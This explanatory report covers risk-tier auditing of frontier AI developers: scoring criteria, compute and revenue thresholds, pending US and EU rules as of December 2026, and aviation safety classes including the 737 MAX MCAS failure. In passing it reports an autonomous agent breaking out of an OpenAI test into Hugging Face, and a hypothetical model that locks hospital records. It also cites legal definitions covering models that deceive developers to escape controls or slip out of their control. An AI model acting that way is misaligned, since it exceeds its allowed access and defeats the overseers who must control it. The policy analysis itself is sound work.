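# Risk-tier auditing of AI developers by a government safety agency: how scoring schemes work and what they can and cannot measure

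## What a risk-tier audit is

In a risk-tier audit, an outside body examines an AI developer or one of its models, places it in one of a few ordered classes according to how dangerous it is, and applies the duties that a law or regulation has already attached to that class. Regulators have sorted aircraft, medical devices and banks in similar ways for decades. One version for AI grades a system on three criteria: how much harm it could do, how far it can act without human direction, and how capable it is of modifying itself or building a better successor.

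Suppose a country has an AI safety agency, and a fictional company called Northmere wants to release a model called Tern. Northmere sends the agency a file describing how it trained the model, what its own staff found when they tested it, which customers will get it and what safeguards will surround it. The agency's staff check the company's test results by running their own tests with the safeguards switched off, and mark Tern from 1 to 4 on each criterion.

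Tern gets a 3 on capacity for harm because, in a practice network laid out like a hospital's, it found a flaw that nobody had planted and used it to lock the patient records. It gets a 2 on autonomy because it finishes about half of the software jobs that take a skilled engineer a day and rarely manages anything longer. It also gets a 2 on self-modification because it can write and debug the code that trains other models, but Northmere's researchers still choose the experiments and judge the results. The agency sets the tier by the highest mark, so Tern goes into Tier 3, although averaging the marks would have put it in Tier 2.

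The regulations set the requirements for Tier 3 before Northmere began training. The company must wait for an outside auditor to check its safeguards, and it may offer the hacking-related functions only to vetted customers. The agency will test the model again in six months or after any major change. If Tern had scored a 4, Northmere could not have released it.

### The terms

Tern is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Each law defines the category differently. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A compute threshold is useful because a company knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but compute is only an indirect measure of ability.

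The hospital exercise was an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a broader, independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and it usually needs records that the public never sees. Northmere evaluated its own model, but an audit would have to be done by someone outside the company.

People who write about AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. In safety engineering, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", the definition used in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In grading an AI system, the hazard is the worst the system could do, regardless of how likely that is.

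In an example with invented numbers, the worst that Tern could do is shut down a region's hospitals, at a cost of $500 million. That shutdown is the hazard. With no safeguards, the chance of someone using Tern this way is 2 percent a year. The inherent risk, meaning the risk before counting safeguards, is 2 percent of $500 million, or an expected loss of $10 million a year. Northmere then adds filters and identity checks that stop nine attempts in ten, which reduces the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected loss to $1 million a year. This remaining expected loss is the residual risk. The hazard is unchanged because a shutdown would still cost $500 million.

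However, the filters run on Northmere's servers, so a thief who copies Tern's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gets the model without the filters. If the chance of a theft is 10 percent a year, and a stolen copy is as dangerous as an unguarded one for that whole year, the chance of a shutdown becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 percent. The expected loss nearly doubles, to $1.9 million. A little over half of that comes from the theft, and an agency that tested only the filters would have missed it.

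Nobody has figures this clean for a real frontier model, and even the list of hazards is open to dispute. Engineers generally count a badly specified goal as a hazard, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether it is hazardous in every system or only in those that are also superintelligent and scheming against their operators. An agency has to settle such questions before it can design a test.

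Capacity for harm is close to a direct measure of hazard. Autonomy and self-modification are not harms in themselves, but a high mark on either is mostly a reason to expect that harm will be more likely, or harder to stop, than the harm score alone would suggest. A system that works for days without supervision gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and it can do damage that no user asked for. A system that can improve itself, or help train its successor, may make last month's marks out of date.

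### Rating a model, a use and a company

Tier 3 was a mark for Tern. It was not a mark for Northmere, or for any product that someone might build on Tern.

A clinic uses Tern to draft appointment letters. The model has no network access, and a receptionist reads each letter before it goes out. A power company gives the same model the passwords to its control-room software and lets it work overnight. The model's abilities are identical, but a mistake at the clinic can be fixed with a phone call, while one at the power company could black out a city. A rating of the use has to consider what the system can reach and who is watching, which no test of the model alone can measure.

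The third object of study is the company itself, Northmere. An inspector might find from access logs and interviews that any of two hundred engineers can copy the weights, and that the head of safety reports to the head of sales. These practices would deserve a bad mark even if Tern were harmless, and a very careful company can still build the most hazardous model in the world.

*Auditing large language models* (2023) divides the work in much the same way, into governance audits, which examine the developer's processes, and model and application audits, which examine the performance of a model and of the products built on it. According to the paper, the three kinds of audit give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them, which seems right. For example, a governance audit's finding that two hundred people can copy a model's weights matters far more once a model audit has shown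 what the model can do.

Readers of existing ratings could easily mistake a company's grade for a grade of its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a private rating by a campaigning non-profit, had a panel of experts grade eight companies on the scale that American universities use. Anthropic got the best score in every domain. The panel graded the companies' efforts to manage harm. It did not measure how dangerous their models are, so Anthropic's grade does not show that it has the safest model.

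Legislators also have to choose between classifying developers and classifying their AI systems, though a bill can combine the two. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by training computation but sorts developers into "large" and "very large" by what they spend on AI. The National AI Charter Act, a framework that its sponsor has not yet introduced as a bill, has separate requirements for companies and systems. A company would need a charter to operate, and each high-risk system would need its own federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

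A case from July 2026 shows why this choice matters. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it counts only incidents outside structured testing. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model. An audit limited to products on sale would have had nothing to rate. Auditors would have had to examine the unreleased model or how the company ran its tests.

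### What tiers are for

An agency could do all of this without tiers, by writing a long report on each model and deciding afresh how to respond. The fullest case for using tiers is *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The report drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It defines tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and responses will follow. The four tiers in its example are acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable.

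Thresholds and responses should be set in advance because a company that learns three weeks before launch that its model can attack hospitals has a strong financial incentive to decide that the risk is tolerable. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest around the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. If the threshold and the response are already written down, the company only has to determine whether the model crossed the threshold, which can still be bitterly disputed but is a question of evidence. Setting them early also lets the company forecast a model's abilities from the planned computation and data, place it in a provisional tier before training starts, and secure the weights from the first day.

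A written threshold has no force if the people it constrains can waive it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce. The risk that companies will waive their own thresholds is one argument for having a government agency set and enforce them. Another is that setting a threshold means deciding how much danger the public should accept. Caputo and colleagues regard that decision as a matter for public deliberation and governments, and note that, without regulation, the companies have been making it themselves.

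Common tiers would also let a government estimate the combined risk that society bears from all developers and identify which systems contribute most to it. Nobody can do this when each developer uses its own categories. Governments also have information to contribute, because the danger from a model depends partly on who might misuse it and how skilled they are, and an intelligence service is better placed to find that out than an AI company.

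It is less obvious what the agency should commit to. Caputo and colleagues describe two approaches. In one, the agency sets a risk budget and the company picks whichever safeguards bring its system under the limit, with auditors or mandatory reporting to verify the result. This is flexible and rewards a company for inventing cheaper protection. In the other, the regulator orders particular safeguards for everyone in a tier, whatever they cost. The second approach may be better while no one can reliably measure how much a given safeguard helps, though it looks cruder. The Northmere calculation depended on the filters stopping nine attempts in ten. If the true figure were five in ten, the agency would have approved a risk several times larger than it believed under the budget approach.

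Both approaches let safeguards move a system into a lower tier, but Caputo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attackers could remove or bypass safeguards. As long as that is the case, a sufficiently capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier no matter what its developer adds. An agency should therefore record both the inherent and the residual rating. If a system is in Tier 2 only because of its filters, it should go back up as soon as someone publishes a way around them.

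The serious objection to committing in advance is that the measurements may not be good enough to justify it. Most risk management for AI has relied on capability tests, which establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Caputo and colleagues concede that numerical estimates for some dangers have unacceptably wide margins of error. They say severity is especially hard to estimate for loss of control, where a system acts against its designers' or users' intent. They propose using numbers where possible, agreed scenarios where not, and capability thresholds as a last resort. That is sensible, but it means that two systems may be placed in the same tier on evidence of very different quality. This problem is worst for autonomy and self-modification, which bear most directly on loss of control.

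The other use of tiers is to allocate scarce inspectors. If the agency has forty technical staff and a thorough inspection takes ten of them three months, it can do sixteen a year. If developers submit sixty models, forty-four will get a less thorough review, and tiers are a defensible way to choose which. Tier 1 might mean a check of the paperwork, and Tier 3 a team on site.

Two American bills contain versions of this trade-off. Under the FRONTIER Act, as the policy newsletter Policy Gradients describes it, a "very large" developer would open its full operations every six months to an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses or registers to assess AI developers. The organization would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. A merely "large" developer would need an auditor only to certify that it follows its own published plan,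 which takes much less work. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A model that most needed review could therefore be released without it if reviewers spent their time on a different one.

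The agency must assign tiers before it inspects models closely, so it first sorts them using evidence that is easy to collect, such as training computation, spending or the developer's own test results. A dangerous model that scores low on those measures gets only the paperwork check. Spot inspections in the lower tiers would catch some of these models, but the agency would have to give up a few of its sixteen full inspections.

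### Where things stand in December 2026

Parts of such a regime exist, and several proposals would go further. The EU's AI Act already places duties on the providers of frontier models, including incident reporting, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines. California, New York and Illinois have state laws on frontier AI, and in September California added the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Federal arrangements are voluntary. They consist of a June executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their models, and an accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September. A reworked FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement,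 in which AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes nearest to the three criteria of capacity for harm, autonomy and self-modification. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. But the bill uses these abilities to define what it would ban, and has no graded scale. None of these American measures, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would grade developers on exactly those three criteria. It is also unclear which of the bills will advance. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s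 worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

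## Who is covered and what the agency can order

Northmere sent its file to the agency because a law required it to. That law has to set an entry test, which determines which companies and models the agency oversees, and a set of powers, which determines what the agency can do about problems it finds. A model not covered by the entry test never gets a tier. If the agency has no power to order anything, a developer can still sell a Tier 4 model despite a bad report.

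### Training compute

Legislators have used training compute, revenue, spending and demonstrated capability as entry tests, often two at a time. A company can estimate its compute from its plans. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

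Suppose Tern has 400 billion parameters and Northmere trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly five times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, but a little under half the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Northmere would have duties under the EU law but not under the American bill, unless it trained a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens.

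Design choices can change the total substantially. Many developers build a model as a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, and the formula then counts only the parameters in use. If Tern used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would fall to 4.8 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Later training raises the total. If Northmere had the original Tern generate 100 trillion tokens of answers to practice problems, this would take about 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10²⁵ operations, because generation needs only two of the formula's six operations per parameter per token. The total would then be 1.28 × 10²⁶, but only if the law counts the operations used for practice. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any "substantial modification", and leaves the criteria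 for the latter to a later rule.

A compute threshold covers the companies doing the largest training runs, even those with no customers. It misses small models trained on a large model's answers, and it misses abilities that come from giving a finished model better tools or more time to work. Over time, cheaper chips let more companies cross a fixed threshold with unremarkable models, while better training methods let models below it reach abilities that used to need far more compute. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models but still miss the capable small ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the regulator raise its thresholds by rule, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. By contrast, the European Commission can designate a model below its 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such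 risk.

### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53, a frontier safety law in force since January 2026, puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test is easy to check against a company's accounts and spares universities and small firms, but it misses companies with rich investors and few customers.

The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test that is meant to close this gap, but as introduced it requires a developer to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. A "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Suppose Northmere has raised $20 billion, spent all of it on AI in three years, and sold $40 million worth of services. Its spending is twice the threshold for a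 very large developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as large. If its training run passed 10²⁶ operations, it would still have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents, but it would not be subject to the annual audit or the independent verification organization.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if the computing for its training would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A newly released model has no prior-year revenue, so the shutdown power would not apply to it during the months when people knew least about it, unless the rules treated it as a continuation of its predecessor.

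Whether a training run meets a spending threshold depends on the price of computing. If that price halves, a run that would have cost $150 million costs $75 million and is no longer covered by the Kill Switch Act, although the resulting model is the same. Revenue thresholds instead cover more companies as the industry grows, including some that legislators may not have had in mind. A company might also split itself up to stay under either kind of threshold, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act measures each developer together with its affiliates.

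### Demonstrated capability

A more direct test would be what the model can do. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Commerce would designate the models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. This test would cover Tern even if it were small, cheap and free to use.

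If the law covers models based on their capabilities, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A developer that tests carelessly, or avoids testing, goes unregulated until the agency investigates. Individual tests become less useful as models learn to pass them, but a threshold such as "can break into a well-defended hospital network" should last longer than one based on the number of computing operations, because it describes the danger itself.

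The best arrangement is probably to use compute or spending to decide who must report and submit to testing, and capability to decide the tier. The agency would also need a way to cover a model that the compute or spending test missed. The EU's regime comes closest to this among those now in force.

### What a finding can trigger

Most of the bills at least give the government a right to be told about problems. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and, outside a designed test, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Reports let an agency learn from one company's accident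 and warn the others, but reporting a problem does not by itself fix it.

The agency needs the power to order corrections, for example that Northmere cut the number of engineers who can copy Tern's weights from two hundred to ten. Fines usually back such orders. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasts a year could cost $365 million. That is 7.3 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 0.7 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would take the same share from both.

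Licensing shifts the burden of delay from the public to the developer. If Northmere can release Tern by default, a slow agency leaves the public exposed. If Northmere needs approval first, each week of review costs the company money. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says that one proposed pre-release gate binds only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department. If an agency with capacity for sixteen full inspections a year had to license all sixty models, its backlog would grow by forty-four a year, and it would face heavy pressure to approve models on paperwork alone.

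An emergency halt is the agency's fastest power and the easiest to abuse, but it stops only the copies that the developer controls. An order to stop serving Tern doesn't affect weights that a thief already has or that Northmere has published for download.

### Rules and pledges already in place

The table includes binding law and voluntary arrangements, which give the government very different powers.

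| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who comes in | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Demand documents, test models, order corrections, restrict or recall a model, fine |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Receive incident reports and seek fines |
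| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Frontier developers | Enforce frontier-safety duties of the same family as SB 53 |
| California's law on AI auditors | Law, enacted September 2026 | Independent auditors of AI products | Set terms for how auditors evaluate products |
| June 2026 executive order | In effect, voluntary for developers | Models that a classified benchmark identifies | Ask to review a model before release |
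| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six companies that signed | Nothing enforceable |

The EU's rules give a public authority the most extensive powers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, providers don't need a licence to release a model. Northmere would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Tern would meet the systemic-risk threshold, but it could then release the model without waiting for an answer.

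American states have asked for less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 requires this but does not let the state halt a model. Trahan's office describes SB 53, Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as closely related frontier-safety statutes. California lawmakers have also proposed rules for auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers.

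At the federal level, the voluntary June order asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for identifying the models it covers. Coverage therefore depends on a capability test, but because the test is classified, a developer without clearance may be unable to tell in advance whether its next model will be covered.

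The White House Accord covers companies whose leaders sign it. The chiefs of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promises internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

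On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. An auditor who starts on time could therefore spend a month at the company before it has minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be the company's own unless the signatories agree on common ones.

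### The federal bills

None of the federal bills is law. Any not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump will still be able to veto what they pass.

The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and forbid them to deploy a model without doing so. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill went to a Senate committee and has not passed.

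The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. That draft would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because it would displace so much state law. The policy director of NetChoice, an industry group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

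The two sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, the bill would still stop states from adding new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

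The bill's definition of catastrophic risk determines the scope of most of the agency's powers. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. SB 53 uses the same figures. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

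The $500 million hospital shutdown that Tern could cause would fall below the money threshold. It would still qualify if more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured. That is quite possible when a region's hospitals shut down, but an assessor would have to show it by estimating the harm from delayed ambulances and missed treatments. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would total $2 billion but might never qualify, because no single incident is large enough.

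An independent verification organization would apply an odder standard, under which a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two equally dangerous models could therefore get different verdicts because one is more useful, and the bill sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk. Regulators weigh benefits against risks elsewhere, for example with medicines, but here the benefits go largely to customers and shareholders, while a catastrophe could harm anyone.

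On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the revised version, which includes the self-improvement duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the revision as of 4 December. It compares the revision with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation regime, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the three would override state laws that are more protective than the federal rules.

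The three proposals differ in what happens to a model by default. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, would create a licensing regime under which developers need approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Rep. Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, set safety standards that models must meet, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

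They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. That seems right in terms of what the government could learn and demand, although MONITOR would give it more control over model releases. SAFE's worst weakness is delay. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and several generations of models could come out in the meantime.

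### Agency discretion and the June restriction

All of these bills leave much to officials' judgment. A good argument for this is that Congress cannot list in advance the ways a future model might be dangerous, and amending a statute takes far longer than training a model. The SAFE draft's sponsors make this argument in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), where Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

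In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Lau and colleagues report that a bipartisan group in Congress demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. At the end of the month, the Commerce Department rescinded the controls but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

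*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says Anthropic's models had such advanced hacking abilities that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut them down. Reps. Lieu and Moran treat this as evidence that the government lacks a power it needs. If the danger was as serious as they say, it is alarming that the government had to rely on a law meant for controlling trade. A statute with an emergency halt would have given it the proper authority.

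The government had no public standard against which anyone could check whether the danger was that serious. By the end of July it had shared draft standards with the AI companies but still not published them, according to Lau and colleagues. Without a standard, the quick reversal is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have fixed something, officials may have changed their minds about the risk, or the original decision may have become too politically damaging.

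Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political misuse. Anthropic faced a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. There may have been a good technical reason for treating them differently, such as a gap in what their models could do, but an administration that wanted to punish one company and spare the other could have produced the same result.

The agency is justified in keeping its exact hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them and attackers would get a list of useful skills. These risks do not justify hiding the threshold, the procedure or the kind of evidence that counts. A judge or a cleared outside expert could examine the secret tests.

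The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would create a more constrained power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and last 90 days, with a new finding needed for each renewal. The Secretary would state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

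If this had been law in June, Anthropic could still have lost access to its market for as long as it did, since the controls lasted less than 45 days. But it would have known why, and what it had to do to get its models back on the market. The government might have tried to avoid the procedure by citing another ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, and a court would have had to decide whether that was a pretext.

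The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of the harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the deaths are not imminent. An official who wanted to use the power freely could probably invoke it for any model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards. This might be the right policy, but Congress should adopt it explicitly.

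Cost is one part of the objection about incumbents, but it is a weak argument on its own as long as the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold stays in place. If an annual audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would take 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million and 0.1 percent of the revenue of one that earns $5 billion. But the Act's audit rule would cover the smaller company only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A company that can spend that much can afford the audits, since three of them would add 1.5 percent to the $1 billion.

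Large developers' influence over the standards is a better reason to worry. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models before the first AI safety summit. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that may later become law, and the AI companies saw the government's draft standards while the public could not. Large developers know the most about how frontier models fail, so an agency should consult them, but they also benefit from rules that fit the safeguards they already use. A newcomer with a cheaper and equally safe method could fail such a rule, and might not find out why if the standard is secret.

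## How aviation, process plants, medical devices, nuclear plants and banks assign risk classes

An agency with legal powers still needs a scale, and it can start from those that other regulators use. Before a product goes into use in aviation, process engineering or medical devices, somebody classifies the harm a failure could do. In nuclear power and banking, inspectors rate how well an operator is running something dangerous, and they keep revising the rating while it operates. An AI agency would need both kinds of judgment. Tern's Tier 3 is a hazard class, while the finding that two hundred Northmere engineers can copy the weights belongs in a rating of the operator.

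### Aircraft and their software

An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and works out what each failure would do to the aircraft, its passengers and its crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these failure conditions into five classes by severity and requires the more severe ones to be rarer. The table gives the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), with the matching software levels from DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

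| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
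| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so its worst class starts far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from an overall target, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. The federation assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition gets a hundredth of the target, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

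Flight testing can't confirm a failure rate that low. To be 95 percent confident that a failure is rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without seeing it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate the system's failure rate from that. Suppose an aircraft has two sensors, needs only one of them, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

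The FAA therefore generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient for the worst class, and the manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Under the US rule for propellers, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, engineers have to rely on judgment and past experience because absolute proof is impossible at such low probabilities.

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't look up a wear rate for it. A bug is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. DO-178C deals with this by setting how much checking the developer must do, but that checking doesn't produce a failure rate. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

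An AI agency could copy the principle today, because it makes developers do more work on more dangerous systems without anyone estimating a probability. The agency could not copy the list of objectives, because much of the work under DO-178C is tracing code back to written requirements, and no engineer wrote Tern's 400 billion parameters to meet a requirement.

### How MCAS escaped closer analysis

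Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, explained in its 2019 final report that the classification exempted Boeing from two more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens if each component fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could produce it. Either analysis should have drawn attention to the reliance on a single sensor.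 The rule against single failures did not apply, because it covers only conditions classified as catastrophic.

Boeing chose the lower class because it expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. It had tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that caused it. On the accident flights, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and made the instruments show conflicting readings, so the pilots had several alarms to interpret at once. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without changing the class.

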